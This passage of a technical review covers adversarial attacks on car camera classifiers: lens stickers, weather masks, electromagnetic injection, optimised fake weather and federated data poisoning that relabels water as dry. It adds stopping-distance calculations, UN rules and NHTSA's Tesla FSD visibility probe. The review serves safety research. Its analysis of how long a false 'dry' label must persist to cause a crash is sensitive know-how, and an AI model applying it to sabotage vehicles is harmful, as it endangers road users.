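Neither result is much evidence about weather labels. The stop-sign attack worked on a picture cropped to the sign, so the stickers covered a good part of the input. A weather classifier usually receives the whole frame. A stop sign 12 metres away covers about 0.3 per cent of a 1,280 by 960 pixel frame from the invented camera.

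### Fake drops on the lens and in the stored image

A mark on the lens covers the same part of every frame, however far away the scene is. Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023), in *AdvRain*, propose a translucent sticker printed with imitation raindrops. Because the sticker would sit so close to the lens, it could produce only blurry dots, without the fine detail of a digital perturbation. The attacker therefore chooses where to put the drops:

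1. Use Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image with the most influence on the network's answer, to select regions.
2. Try random positions in those regions, and simulate a drop at each by blurring and distorting the pixels under it.
3. Keep the position that reduces accuracy most, then repeat for the next drop.

Guesmi and colleagues tested this on two general object classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, using images that the networks had classified correctly. Twenty drops with a radius of 10 pixels, which cover at most an eighth of the image, cut accuracy to 59 per cent for VGG-19 and 69 per cent for ResNet-34. With a radius of 15 pixels, accuracy fell to 37 and 55 per cent. (The abstract gives a fall of more than 45 and 40 percentage points for 20 drops, which doesn't match the table for the smaller drops.)

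In the team's example, one random arrangement of drops lowered the classifier's accuracy by 3 percentage points, another unoptimised arrangement lowered it by 24, and the chosen arrangement lowered it by 60. Accuracy also varied by class. With 20 small drops, VGG-19 still recognised 82 per cent of parrots but only 22 per cent of Walker hounds, which it has to distinguish from many similar breeds. Closely related road-surface classes such as "wet" and "water" could be vulnerable for the same reason.

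All these results come from drops simulated in stored images. Guesmi and colleagues describe how an attacker would print and attach the sticker, but report no measurements with one on a real lens. They acknowledge that a sticker may not work on a different camera and that poor placement or different lighting could weaken its effect.

The fakeWeather attack of Marchisio and colleagues imitates a dirty lens but changes the stored image, so the attacker needs access to the car's computer. The attacker needs to know only the size of the network's input. The team studied photographs of rain, snow and hail, and drew fixed masks of light grey or nearly white pixels. The rain mask has dense clusters of drops below a V shape and scattered drops above it. The snow mask has more flakes in the middle third of the picture.

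They applied the masks to 200 images from CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of masked images each network misclassified alongside its ordinary error rate on the full test set.

| Mask | LeNet-5 | ResNet-32 | CapsNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 20% |
| Rain | 72% | 67% | 36% |
| Snow | 75.5% | 79.5% | 30% |
| Hail | 82.5% | 78.5% | 63% |

Marchisio and colleagues count every misclassified image as a successful attack, apparently including those the network would have got wrong anyway. The lowest success rate, 30 per cent, is only about 10 points above CapsNet's normal error rate.

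The images are also only 32 by 32 pixels. The published method for the snow mask turns about 150 of the 1,024 pixels nearly white, and one hailstone spans an eighth of the image's width. Marks of the same size in pixels would be specks in a frame from a car's camera, so these success rates can't be applied to cars.

### Electromagnetic interference with the camera

An attacker can also disturb the signal between the sensor and the computer. In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues study electromagnetic signal injection, in which a transmitter near the camera induces false signals in its circuits. They cite another team's earlier work showing that a device the size of a credit card could do this while a car was operating.

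The interference makes the camera lose rows of the image. Sensor rows usually alternate between red-green and green-blue measurements, so when one row is missing, software can assign the wrong colours to the next, leaving a coloured strip across the picture. Liao and colleagues simulated this by replacing red and blue values with green ones and vice versa.

To check the simulation, they used 100 ordinary photographs that other researchers had recaptured under real interference at three strengths, producing 300 attacked images. They made simulated versions with the same number of strips in the same places and ran about a dozen object detectors on both sets. The loss of accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sets. This supports the simulation, although a test with so few detectors could miss a moderate difference.

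The team then added strips to images from BDD100K and tested three driving networks. Severe attacks, with 13 to 20 strips, reduced the vehicle-detection score by 56 per cent in rainy images, 62 per cent in snowy ones and 66 per cent in clear ones. The score for marking the drivable area fell by only 11 to 13 per cent. In some images, the network started to treat the oncoming lane as drivable.

This experiment uses weather as a test condition and measures how well the networks find vehicles in rain. It doesn't test whether they can recognise rain, because they don't predict the weather. Researchers could easily test weather recognition by running a weather classifier on the same altered images and comparing its predictions with the dataset's weather tags.

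The simulation might understate how much interference affects images of road surfaces. It swaps colour values, which changes little on grey asphalt or white snow, where red, green and blue are nearly equal. In a real camera, raw green values are often higher than red and blue until software corrects them, so interference could tint a grey road noticeably. A road-surface test would need images from a camera under real interference.

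### Simulated weather optimised to mislead

Some researchers keep the weather realistic and search for the version that does the most damage. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* describes a generator that smears bright random dots into streaks, as a camera's exposure would. An attack then adjusts the density, direction and brightness of the rain using the gradient of an object classifier. (Confusingly, this paper also calls its method AdvRain.)

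As a control, its experiments included ordinary synthetic rain of the same magnitude, which made the classifier fail on 45.5 per cent of images, compared with 98.6 per cent for optimised rain. The same images made three other classifiers fail in 50 to 63 per cent of cases with optimised rain and 42 to 44 per cent with ordinary rain. Most of the advantage from optimisation therefore disappeared when the attacker did not have the target network.

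The researchers also sprayed water from a watering can and used an electric fan to blow it in roughly the computed direction. An object detector failed on the resulting picture. The researchers show only one scene and no unadjusted spray for comparison, so ordinary spray might have had the same effect.

*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* applies the idea to steering. A generator φ learns to turn clear driving images into foggy ones. During training, it also minimises

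θ − |N(φ(x)) − N(x)|

where N(x) is the steering network's angle for the clear image x, and θ is the smallest change the attacker wants, set at 0.5 radians (29 degrees). Fog from this generator moved the steering angle by an average of 0.58 to 1.31 radians, or 33 to 75 degrees, compared with fog from a generator trained without the attack term. The images were only 128 pixels square. When ten people judged the fog's realism, slightly under half of the responses rated it real enough.

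Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn's *Distracting Downpour* attacks networks that estimate how each part of a picture moves between two frames. Its simulated snowflakes have positions in three-dimensional space, so they pass behind objects and move plausibly as the camera moves. The attack adjusts each flake's position, colour and transparency. On scenes from an animated film, random snow changed the estimates of RAFT, a widely used network, by an average of 5.0 pixels, and optimised snow by 10.3.

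| Simulated weather | Output attacked | Effect without optimisation | Effect with optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain streaks | Object label | 45.5% of images misclassified | 98.6% |
| Drops on the lens | Object label | 3 points of accuracy lost | 60 points |
| Snowflakes | Motion | 5.0 pixels of change | 10.3 pixels |

The snow experiment also suggests that weather attacks are a poor substitute for tests with small pixel changes. FlowFormer, one of the most accurate motion networks, was the least affected by optimised snow but the most affected by a standard small-perturbation attack. FlowNet2, an older and less accurate network, was the most affected by snow but among the less affected by the small perturbation. A weather classifier's resistance to painted rain might likewise be a poor guide to its resistance to invisible noise.

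Schmalfuss and colleagues optimise snow to find out how networks behave in the worst case. They don't present their method as a practical threat, and they write that manipulating real weather is "clearly impossible". Wang, Ba and colleagues (2022) have a similar aim in *Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness*. They argue that many robustness tests are too optimistic because they use random weather, or weather from the same generator used in training. They instead use physics simulations of rain and snow to test classifiers of street views.

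### When "rain" is the right answer

These experiments with fake or simulated weather measure an object label, a steering angle or an estimate of motion, but never a weather or road-surface label. The overview by Schmalfuss and colleagues of eight earlier adversarial weather attacks covers classification, object detection, segmentation, human pose and steering, but doesn't list weather recognition as a target.

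These methods would raise the same problem as the synthetic weather in *A-BDD* if they were used against a weather classifier, because "rainy" may be the right answer for a picture with rain painted in. The problem does not arise for an object classifier, because painting rain over a lorry does not change the correct label.

The false "rainy" label could still matter, because a car has to respond to the real weather. Training the network to resist small pixel changes wouldn't help, since the network would have labeled the picture correctly. The car would need other evidence, such as a rain sensor or a second camera.

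An experiment on weather labels should therefore have people label the altered pictures too. If people still see clear weather and the network classifies the pictures as rain, only the network has made an error. The experiment should also compare the optimised pattern with ordinary rain of the same strength. Without that control, a high success rate might only show that the classifier can recognise rain.

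Painted rain or snow would also normally shift a weather label toward "rain" or "snow", which is the less dangerous direction. To produce a false "clear" or "dry", the attacker has to hide evidence already in the scene, and adding more rain or snow is unlikely to do that.

### Possible routes to a false weather or road-surface label

The evidence for each entry point varies widely.

| Entry point | Most plausible false label | Best evidence | Does it include a weather or road-surface label? |
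|---|---|---|---|
| Image in memory | Any, including "clear" or "dry" | Attacks on a Tesla's rain score and on research classifiers | Yes, for weather |
| Display in the scene | Rain | Keen Lab's television test | Yes, a rain score on one car |
| Marks on the road | Wet or icy | Keen Lab's lane stickers | No |
| Sticker on the lens | Rain or fog, possibly dry | Drops simulated in stored images | No |
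| Interference with the sensor | Unpredictable | Real and simulated coloured strips | No |

The display is the only physical attack with direct evidence, and it worked in only one direction. It could plausibly make other cars that detect rain with a camera report rain falsely, if the picture filled enough of the camera's view.

An attacker could mark the road to fool a road-surface classifier, particularly one that receives only a cropped patch of road. A dark, glossy coating might make dry asphalt look wet. Making an icy road look dry is harder without changing the ice itself. Scattering sand on it would change the image but also the grip, so the new label might be partly right. Pouring water on a dry road would not be an attack on the network, because "wet" would then be the correct label.

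A lens sticker is the most plausible physical way to cause the more dangerous error, classifying a wet road as dry. A few blurry dots over the road area might do this in frame after frame, because blur removes the fine texture that probably helps a network tell wet asphalt from dry. This is speculation, since the AdvRain results concern object labels, and blur might just as easily make a dry road look wet. A sticker is even less likely to hide snow, which changes the brightness of the whole road.

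Electromagnetic interference is better suited to disrupting a camera than to forcing a particular label. In the real attacks, more power produced more strips in the image, but the attacker had far less control than with a digital perturbation, which can change each pixel separately. Any change from "ice" to "dry" would be largely luck, and a car could check for the strips as a sign of a fault.

An attack on the lens would be cheap to test. Researchers could film the same wet and dry roads through clean glass, through randomly placed printed drops, and through printed drops positioned to make a road-surface classifier output "dry", then run the classifier on all three sets. If only the chosen positions changed the label from "wet" to "dry", and people still saw a wet road, that would be the first direct evidence from this group of methods that a physical attack can change a road-surface label.

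## Calculation and simulation: what a wrong label does to speed and braking

Most of the experiments described so far end with a changed label or score. Whether that change endangers anyone depends on what the car does with the label, how fast it is going and how long the error lasts. Researchers have published few measurements of this danger for weather or road-surface labels, so much of the evidence comes from calculations based on simple mechanics.

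### A snowy road classified as dry

When a car has to stop, it covers some distance before the brakes act, and then slows at a rate that depends on grip. For a speed v, a delay t, a friction coefficient μ and gravity g (9.81 m/s²), the stopping distance on a level road is

d = v·t + v²/(2μg)

Solving for v gives the highest speed from which the car can stop within d:

v = μg·(√(t² + 2d/(μg)) − t)

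Suppose a car has 80 metres of clear road ahead, perhaps because of a crest, and needs 1 second to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes. It can safely drive at up to 97 km/h on dry asphalt (μ = 0.7), but only 57 km/h on snow (μ = 0.2).

Suppose the road is snowy, but the network labels it "dry" and the car drives at 97 km/h. It needs about 212 metres to stop. It travels 27 of its 80 metres before the brakes act, and braking over the other 53 metres slows it by only 15 km/h. The car reaches the 80-metre point at about 82 km/h.

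The same error can be harmless on a straight road with a long view. With 300 metres of clear road, a car could stop from 117 km/h even on this snow. Bends are dangerous even without an obstacle, because the tyres can hold a flat bend of radius R only up to a speed of √(μgR). For a radius of 200 metres, that limit is 133 km/h on the dry road and 71 km/h on the snow, so a car entering the snowy bend at 97 km/h would slide.

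These friction values are illustrative, but both fall within the 0.09 to 0.82 grip scale of the optical sensors that Ojala and Alamikkotervo (2024) used beside Finnish roads in *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features*. A car's actual grip also depends on its tyres.

Their results also show how wrong a camera-based estimate can be without an attacker. They trained networks to predict the sensor's reading from roadside camera images, and tested them at stations the networks had never seen. The best network was wrong by 0.15 on average on a scale they had stretched to run from 0 to 1, or about 0.11 in the original units. If a car on snow with a μ of 0.2 used an estimate of 0.31, it would drive at 69 km/h and reach the 80-metre point at 41 km/h. The comparison is rough, because roadside cameras have a better view of the road than a car's camera.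 Some of the error may also come from the data, since a few cameras were up to 1.5 kilometres from their sensor.

### A dry road classified as snowy

If the network labels a dry road "snow", the car drives at 57 km/h where 97 km/h would be safe, which adds about 26 seconds per kilometre. The car can stop well within the distance it can see, so the main danger is that a vehicle behind will hit it.

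If a following driver copies the car's braking exactly, but τ seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by

Δv·τ

where Δv is the total drop in speed, here 11.1 metres per second. A driver who follows 1 second behind at 97 km/h has a gap of 27 metres. Reacting after 1.5 seconds uses up 17 of them, and a collision requires a delay of more than 2.4 seconds.

A driver behind who doesn't react will hit the car however it slows down. If the car brakes as hard as the dry road allows, the collision comes after 3.2 seconds, with a speed difference of 40 km/h. If it slows gently, at 1.5 m/s², the driver has 6 seconds to notice, and the speed difference is 32 km/h. A false "snow" label is therefore much less dangerous if the car responds by slowing gradually. Repeated switching between "dry" and "snow" could be worse than a steady error, because each switch would surprise the driver behind.

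### How long the error has to last

Accelerating from 57 to 97 km/h at a normal 1.5 m/s² takes 7.4 seconds, during which the car travels 159 metres and a camera running at 30 frames a second takes 222 images. For the car to reach 97 km/h, an attacker has to keep the label wrong throughout. The table shows what happens if the error ends earlier, at the moment an obstacle comes into view 80 metres ahead on the snow.

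| Duration of the false "dry" | Frames | Speed reached | Stopping distance on snow | Speed at 80 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57 km/h | 80 m | 0 |
| 1 second | 30 | 63 km/h | 94 m | 27 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 90 | 73 km/h | 126 m | 48 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 150 | 84 km/h | 162 m | 65 km/h |
| 7.4 seconds | 222 | 97 km/h | 212 m | 82 km/h |

One second has such a large effect only because the car started at the limit of what was safe. A car with a reasonable safety margin would lose part of it and still stop in time. A single false frame adds less than 0.2 km/h.

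A wrong label is far more dangerous when the car is already doing 97 km/h on dry asphalt as it approaches a snowy stretch. Suppose its camera can classify the surface 40 metres ahead. The car covers that distance in 1.5 seconds, or 44 frames. With a correct label, it has just enough room to slow to 57 km/h before the snow, since hard braking on dry asphalt takes 35 metres. If the label stays "dry" for those 44 frames, the car enters the snow at full speed. Even if the label is correct from then on, slowing to 57 km/h on the snow takes at least another 5.7 seconds and 121 metres.

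In the first case the attacker has to make the car speed up, while in the second the attacker only has to keep it from slowing down. Errors that occur without an attacker, which Nolte and colleagues found in runs of several frames, also matter more in the second case. A run of ten misclassified frames would raise an accelerating car's speed by about 2 km/h, but could use up almost a quarter of the warning before a snowy patch.

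The car may also produce fewer labels than camera frames, which would leave the attacker fewer to change. Nolte and colleagues' better network took 94 milliseconds per image on a graphics card of the time. At that rate, the car gets about 79 labels in 7.4 seconds and 16 in 1.5 seconds.

How easily an attacker can sustain the error depends on where they introduce the perturbation. An attacker who controls the image in memory could alter every frame, though the perturbation would have to keep working as the view changed. A sticker on the lens stays in place, but a car may drive past a roadside display within a few seconds. The car could also cut an error short by voting over frames or sensing wheel slip.

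### Speed and weather in the UN rules

These calculations assume that the car chooses its speed according to the surface. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires something close to this for automated lane keeping systems, which control speed and steering within a lane on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation has applied since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised it to 130 km/h.

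The manufacturer declares a top speed for ideal conditions. While driving, the system has to set its own lower maximum based on its surroundings and what its sensors can detect. It must slow down for bad weather and be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from the maximum it has set.

The detection range must be at least 46 metres for a declared speed of 60 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. The figures for speeds above 60 km/h are based on braking at 5 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of about 0.51. Braking this hard from 100 km/h takes 77 metres, which leaves 13 metres, or just under half a second, for the delay before braking starts. Because cars can't brake this hard on a slippery road, the system must also reduce its maximum speed to suit the braking it can achieve. By the same arithmetic, a system with a range of 90 metres would have to stay below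 about 64 km/h on snow with a μ of 0.2. The slippery-road rule seems to come from 2021 talks on allowing higher speeds, which are documented on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

The requirement lets manufacturers decide how the system detects a slippery road, and it doesn't mention a camera label. If a manufacturer relied on such a label alone, a false "dry" on a slippery road would defeat the rule. Under another clause, a single perception malfunction "without failure" should not lead to a hazardous event. A false label from working equipment seems to fit this description. The manufacturer has to explain its safeguards and demonstrate them to the technical service that assesses the system. United Nations rules refer to a separate regulation, No. 155, for cyber-attacks.

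Bad weather can also end automated driving. The regulation lists it among the unplanned events for which a system asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system has to perform a risk-minimising manoeuvre, such as stopping. A false "clear" label could delay the takeover request until conditions were worse.

Rules are looser for systems that leave the driver in charge. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems (published on EUR-Lex) allows for systems that may not recognise some environmental conditions, and the driver is expected to remain in control at all times.

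In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185. It sets common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the method as a safety case, in which the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation will take effect for every party that doesn't object or opt out, under the procedure in a United Nations notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

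A manufacturer that used a camera label to set speed on snow would presumably have to cover false labels in its safety case. It is less clear whether anyone would test for them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain submitted a paper in September 2026 pointing out that Regulation 185 sets some requirements without providing for their assessment.

The new rules could also apply to needless slowing, because the draft included a requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of British guidance from April 2026, normal driving doesn't breach this requirement, even when other road users have to adjust their speed, such as when a car slows for traffic lights. Driving at 57 km/h on a fast, dry road because of a false "snow" label would be harder to defend as normal.

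### Other uses of the label

The label affects following distance less than it affects speed. If two cars brake at the same rate from the same speed, the gap only has to cover the distance the second car travels before it starts braking, whatever the surface. Grip matters when the car in front has better tyres. Suppose both cars are doing 60 km/h on snow, and the front one brakes with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.3 while the other brakes 1 second later with a μ of 0.2. The second car needs a gap of 40 metres. Regulation 157's minimum at this speed is 26.7 metres, which depends only on the car's speed, though a separate clause requires the system to avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes fully. A car might therefore leave a larger gap on snow, and a false "dry" label would remove the extra distance.

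For automatic emergency braking, the label could determine when the car starts to brake. From 50 km/h, full braking takes 14 metres on the dry road and 49 metres on the snowy one. A car on snow that waits until the obstacle is 14 metres away hits it at about 42 km/h. A production system that always assumes dry-road friction would have the same collision on snow without any attack. In a future car that uses the label, a false "snow" label on a dry road could trigger braking 35 metres too early, perhaps for an obstacle that the driver was about to steer around.

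Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) suggest in *DEFEND* that a car that detects a waterlogged road could change its speed, activate traction control or adjust its suspension. Ojala and Alamikkotervo point out that a detailed map of grip across the road would help with steering, because tyre tracks can have much more grip than the snow between them. They also suggest that roadside cameras could tell passing vehicles to slow down and avoid braking sharply. An attacker could then affect many cars by fooling only one camera. None of these papers describes a production car that uses a camera's road-surface label in these ways.

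| Use of the label | Effect of a false "dry" on snow | Effect of a false "snow" on a dry road | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit set by the car | Drives too fast | Slows needlessly | UN rules require speed to suit the weather, but not a camera label |
| Following distance | Gap may be too short | Gap longer than necessary | UN minimum up to 60 km/h depends on speed alone |
| Emergency-braking timing | Brakes too late | Brakes too early | Production systems assume dry friction, according to one recent paper |
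| Controller settings | Commands exceed the available grip | Weaker response than the road allows | Proposed, and simulated for racing |
| Leaving the operational design domain | Keeps driving in unsuitable weather | Hands over or stops needlessly | UN rules list bad weather as grounds for a handover; operators have also made the decision themselves |

### Testing the whole loop

In a closed-loop test, the network's output controls the car, and the car's movement changes the next image. The test can therefore show whether errors cancel out or build up. A brief false label may have no effect, but errors can build up if the car speeds up, because it then sees less of the road before it has to react.

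The closest evidence on weather labels comes from Yang, Kim and colleagues, whose attacks on weather and road-type classifiers made a speed controller unstable. Two of their three image sets were recordings from real roads, so the controller's actions couldn't affect later images. The driving tests of attacks on vision-language models didn't isolate weather errors.

Al Islam and El-Wakeel did run closed-loop tests on a small Duckiebot robot, but only for network faults. A delay of 150 to 250 milliseconds, which they equate to losing three or four frames, made the robot miss stop signs. That is far fewer than the 222 frames in the calculation above, but the delay affected every command throughout the run, including steering, which has to be right from moment to moment. A car can better tolerate brief errors in a label that affects only its speed limit, because speed changes slowly.

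The robot results are also less certain than they look. According to the paper's text, the robot stopped at all three signs with a packet loss of 0.5 per cent, but in the table it missed the third. The table has only one entry for each sign and setting, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

Researchers could measure the effect of a wrong road-surface label without attacking the classifier. In a simulated car that uses the label, they could replace the correct value with "dry" for a set number of frames and record the car's speed when an obstacle appears. They could repeat this for errors of 1, 10, 50 and 200 frames, both for a car already on snow and for one about to reach it. This would show how long an error has to last before it causes a collision. A separate attack experiment could then test whether a perturbation can keep the label wrong for that long.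 Crash investigations can supply real cases of cars going too fast for the conditions, but they don't let researchers control the label.

### Measuring how dangerous each wrong label is

Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, propose a measure that, unlike a plain attack success rate, gives more weight to larger errors. They arrange the six friction labels of RSCD by danger: dry, wet, water, fresh snow, melted snow and ice. If the true label is number i in this list and the predicted one is number j, the weight is

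dᵢⱼ = (e/2)^|i − j|

where e is 2.718. A correct label has a weight of 1, and each extra step multiplies the weight by about 1.36. If nᵢⱼ is the number of test images with true label i and predicted label j, the weighted error is

Error = 1 − Σᵢ nᵢᵢ / Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼnᵢⱼ

Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. The weighted error is 13 per cent if the other ten are all one step off, but 34 per cent if they are all pictures of ice that the network labels "dry".

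Liu and Papadimitratos chose the exponential formula to give distant labels more weight and didn't derive it from driving measurements. The table compares the weights with the earlier example, in which the network labels the road "dry", so the car drives at 97 km/h and has 80 metres to stop. The friction coefficients are again illustrative.

| True surface | Friction coefficient | Steps from "dry" | Weight | Stopping distance | Speed at 80 metres |
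|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 101 m | 52 km/h |
| Water | 0.35 | 2 | 1.85 | 133 m | 69 km/h |
| Fresh snow | 0.2 | 3 | 2.51 | 212 m | 82 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 5 | 4.64 | 398 m | 90 km/h |

No single set of weights can match both how far past 80 metres the car stops and how fast it is going at 80 metres. The distance grows even faster than the weights, from 21 metres on the wet road to 318 metres on ice. The speed rises steeply at first, then levels off as it approaches the car's original speed, which it can't exceed.

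The formula also gives mistaking ice for a dry road the same weight as mistaking a dry road for ice. Liu and Papadimitratos recognize that these errors differ, and limit their attacks to those that make the road seem safer. They leave the opposite kind, which could make cars slow down or pull over, to later work. However, their weighted error includes mistakes in both directions. A measure of danger on the road would need separate totals for overestimating and underestimating grip.

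Their attack poisons the training data, not the images seen while driving. It targets federated learning, in which each car trains a copy of the network on its own pictures and a server averages the copies, so the pictures never leave the car. Liu and Papadimitratos simulated 40 cars, and the server chose eight of them at random in each of 60 rounds. Twelve of the 40 were malicious and labelled their pictures of water as "dry" before training.

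| Network | Water images classified correctly | Attack success rate | Accuracy over all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77% → 51% | 6% → 46% | 86% → 82% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 80% → 60% | 4% → 33% | 87% → 84% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 83% → 58% | 4% → 49% | 88% → 84% |

(Each cell shows the result without the attack, then with it. The server used no defence.)

Overall accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points, so someone who checked only that figure could easily miss the attack. When 16 of the 40 cars were malicious, the attack's success rate for EfficientNet-B1 rose to 49 per cent.

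In their later paper, Liu and Papadimitratos define the success rate as the share of images with the true label to which the network assigns the attacker's label. By that definition, the correctly classified and successfully attacked shares can't add up to more than 100 per cent, but for DeiT-Tiny they add up to 107. The 2025 paper must have calculated one of them differently, and the fall in correctly classified water images is probably the safer figure.

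One weighted error is also inconsistent with the accuracy reported beside it. The weighted error can never be lower than the ordinary error rate, because no weight is below 1. But for EfficientNet-B1 with the Krum defence, the paper reports a weighted error of 24.38 per cent and an accuracy of 74.82 per cent, which implies an ordinary error of 25.18 per cent. The weighted error for the undefended network, in the row above, is unusually high at 37.57 per cent, so the two entries may have been swapped. If so, the attack raised the weighted error on friction labels by an average of about 4.6 percentage points, not the 9.01 that Liu and Papadimitratos report.

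A poisoned network can misclassify standing water whenever the car meets it, for as long as the car uses that network, so an attacker doesn't have to sustain the error with a perturbation that follows the car or adapts to each new frame. If about a third to a half of water images are classified as "dry", and neighbouring frames look alike, some flooded stretches could be mislabelled from start to finish. Liu and Papadimitratos didn't measure this because they tested separate images.

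### Driving networks with no label

An end-to-end driving network has no label to count as wrong, but the mechanics of stopping are the same, so researchers can measure the error from the speed that the network chooses. Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives the lowest friction coefficient at which that speed would be safe:

μ = v² / (2g(d − v·t))

If a network drives a car at 75 km/h with 80 metres of clear road and a 1-second delay, the speed is safe only if μ is at least 0.37. On snow with a μ of 0.2, that is too fast, regardless of what happened inside the network. To test an attack, researchers could run the same snowy scene with and without the perturbation and compare the minimum μ that the car's speed requires in each run. Each run should last several seconds, because researchers can infer little about the speed the car will reach from a change in a single acceleration command.

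This test shows that the car is going too fast but not why. The perturbation might have hidden the snow, or made the network misjudge a speed limit or the distance to the car in front. Japan raised a similar problem in a paper for UN regulators in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper lists limited insight into how end-to-end systems make decisions, and difficulty in reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. Japan proposes that regulators identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need separate requirements, and only then amend the rules.

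A partial remedy would be to train a small classifier to predict the road surface from the driving network's internal features. If an attack changed the classifier's output from "snow" to "dry" and also raised the car's speed, overestimated grip would be a plausible cause. This wouldn't be proof, because the driving network might not use the same features to set the speed.

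## Field records: wrong visibility estimates in cars on the road

Cars on public roads sometimes estimate camera visibility wrongly even when no one is attacking them. These failures are relevant to adversarial perturbations because they show what happens when a camera-only system keeps driving as if its view were clear. Crash records contain real examples of the kind of error that the stopping-distance calculations had to assume.

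The best-documented cases involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility.

### What degradation detection should do

In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar from its driver-assistance system and rely on cameras alone. It also added a function that NHTSA calls degradation detection. The function is meant to recognise when conditions such as glare, fog or dust reduce what the cameras can see, and to warn the driver in time to take over.

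The result is a judgement about visibility, which only partly overlaps with a weather label. Fog affects both, but low sun can blind a camera on a day that annotators would label clear. NHTSA's July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the car can't clear for itself. The agency notes that wipers may deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. The investigation therefore provides little evidence about recognising ordinary rain, and none about recognising a wet or icy road.

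Tesla hasn't published how the function works, but NHTSA's questions give some idea. The agency names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asks for the size of the training set, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the threshold, and the counts of correct and incorrect detections. These questions would make sense if the function were a trained classifier whose score is compared with a threshold, much like the rain classifier in the 2019 wiper test.

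### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened its first inquiry because of four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The other three involved Model 3 cars, and one report alleged an injury.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters story in Malay Mail, the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes and six more incidents that may be related. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD. Fewer may use it, and NHTSA has asked Tesla which vehicles had an active subscription.

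Reuters counted one fatal crash and two with injuries. NHTSA's table lists two injury incidents but only one injury and one death, so the fatal crash is probably one of those two incidents.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers included more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

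In those additional crashes, FSD failed to track the vehicle ahead, and degradation detection failed to give the driver a useful warning. An adversarial perturbation that targeted the visibility score alone would cause only the second failure. On a clear day, FSD could still detect the car in front and brake for it. To reproduce these crashes, an attacker would have to keep the score at "clear" in real fog or glare, or attack object detection as well. The crashes are good evidence that a missed warning is dangerous when visibility is poor, but they provide little evidence that a false label would be dangerous by itself.

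The field records also can't show how often degradation detection fails. NHTSA counts crashes, so a car that drove through dust without a warning and hit nothing doesn't appear in its data. The agency has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many times visibility was poor.

### Tesla's update

Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

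Tesla's own analysis, which NHTSA repeats, found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. That could mean the driver would have been warned earlier, not that the crash would have been avoided. If Tesla is right, the update would apparently have made no difference to the other six.

Tesla has also promoted a different remedy, "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA's closing document for the first inquiry (2026), Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that this eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for the tests behind this claim and for its assessment of whether the technique would have helped in each crash. Even if the technique solves the glare problem, it may do little about fog or dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

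### Warnings and false alarms

A correct visibility estimate does not help if the driver misses the warning. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and what testing Tesla did to see whether drivers notice the alert.

False alarms may be part of the reason, although Tesla hasn't said so publicly. They can far outnumber correct warnings. Suppose visibility is poor in one minute out of every 1,000, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those minutes but also gives false alarms in 1 per cent of clear ones. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it would produce 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it.

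Engineers could raise the threshold until only 0.05 per cent of clear minutes set off an alarm. If that cut the detection rate to 60 per cent, the system would give 60 correct warnings and 50 false ones. Drivers would take the alert more seriously, but it would miss 40 minutes of poor visibility.

Raising the threshold also brings many foggy frames closer to it, so a smaller perturbation can hide the fog. An attacker who wants to cause a false alarm on a clear road then needs a larger one.

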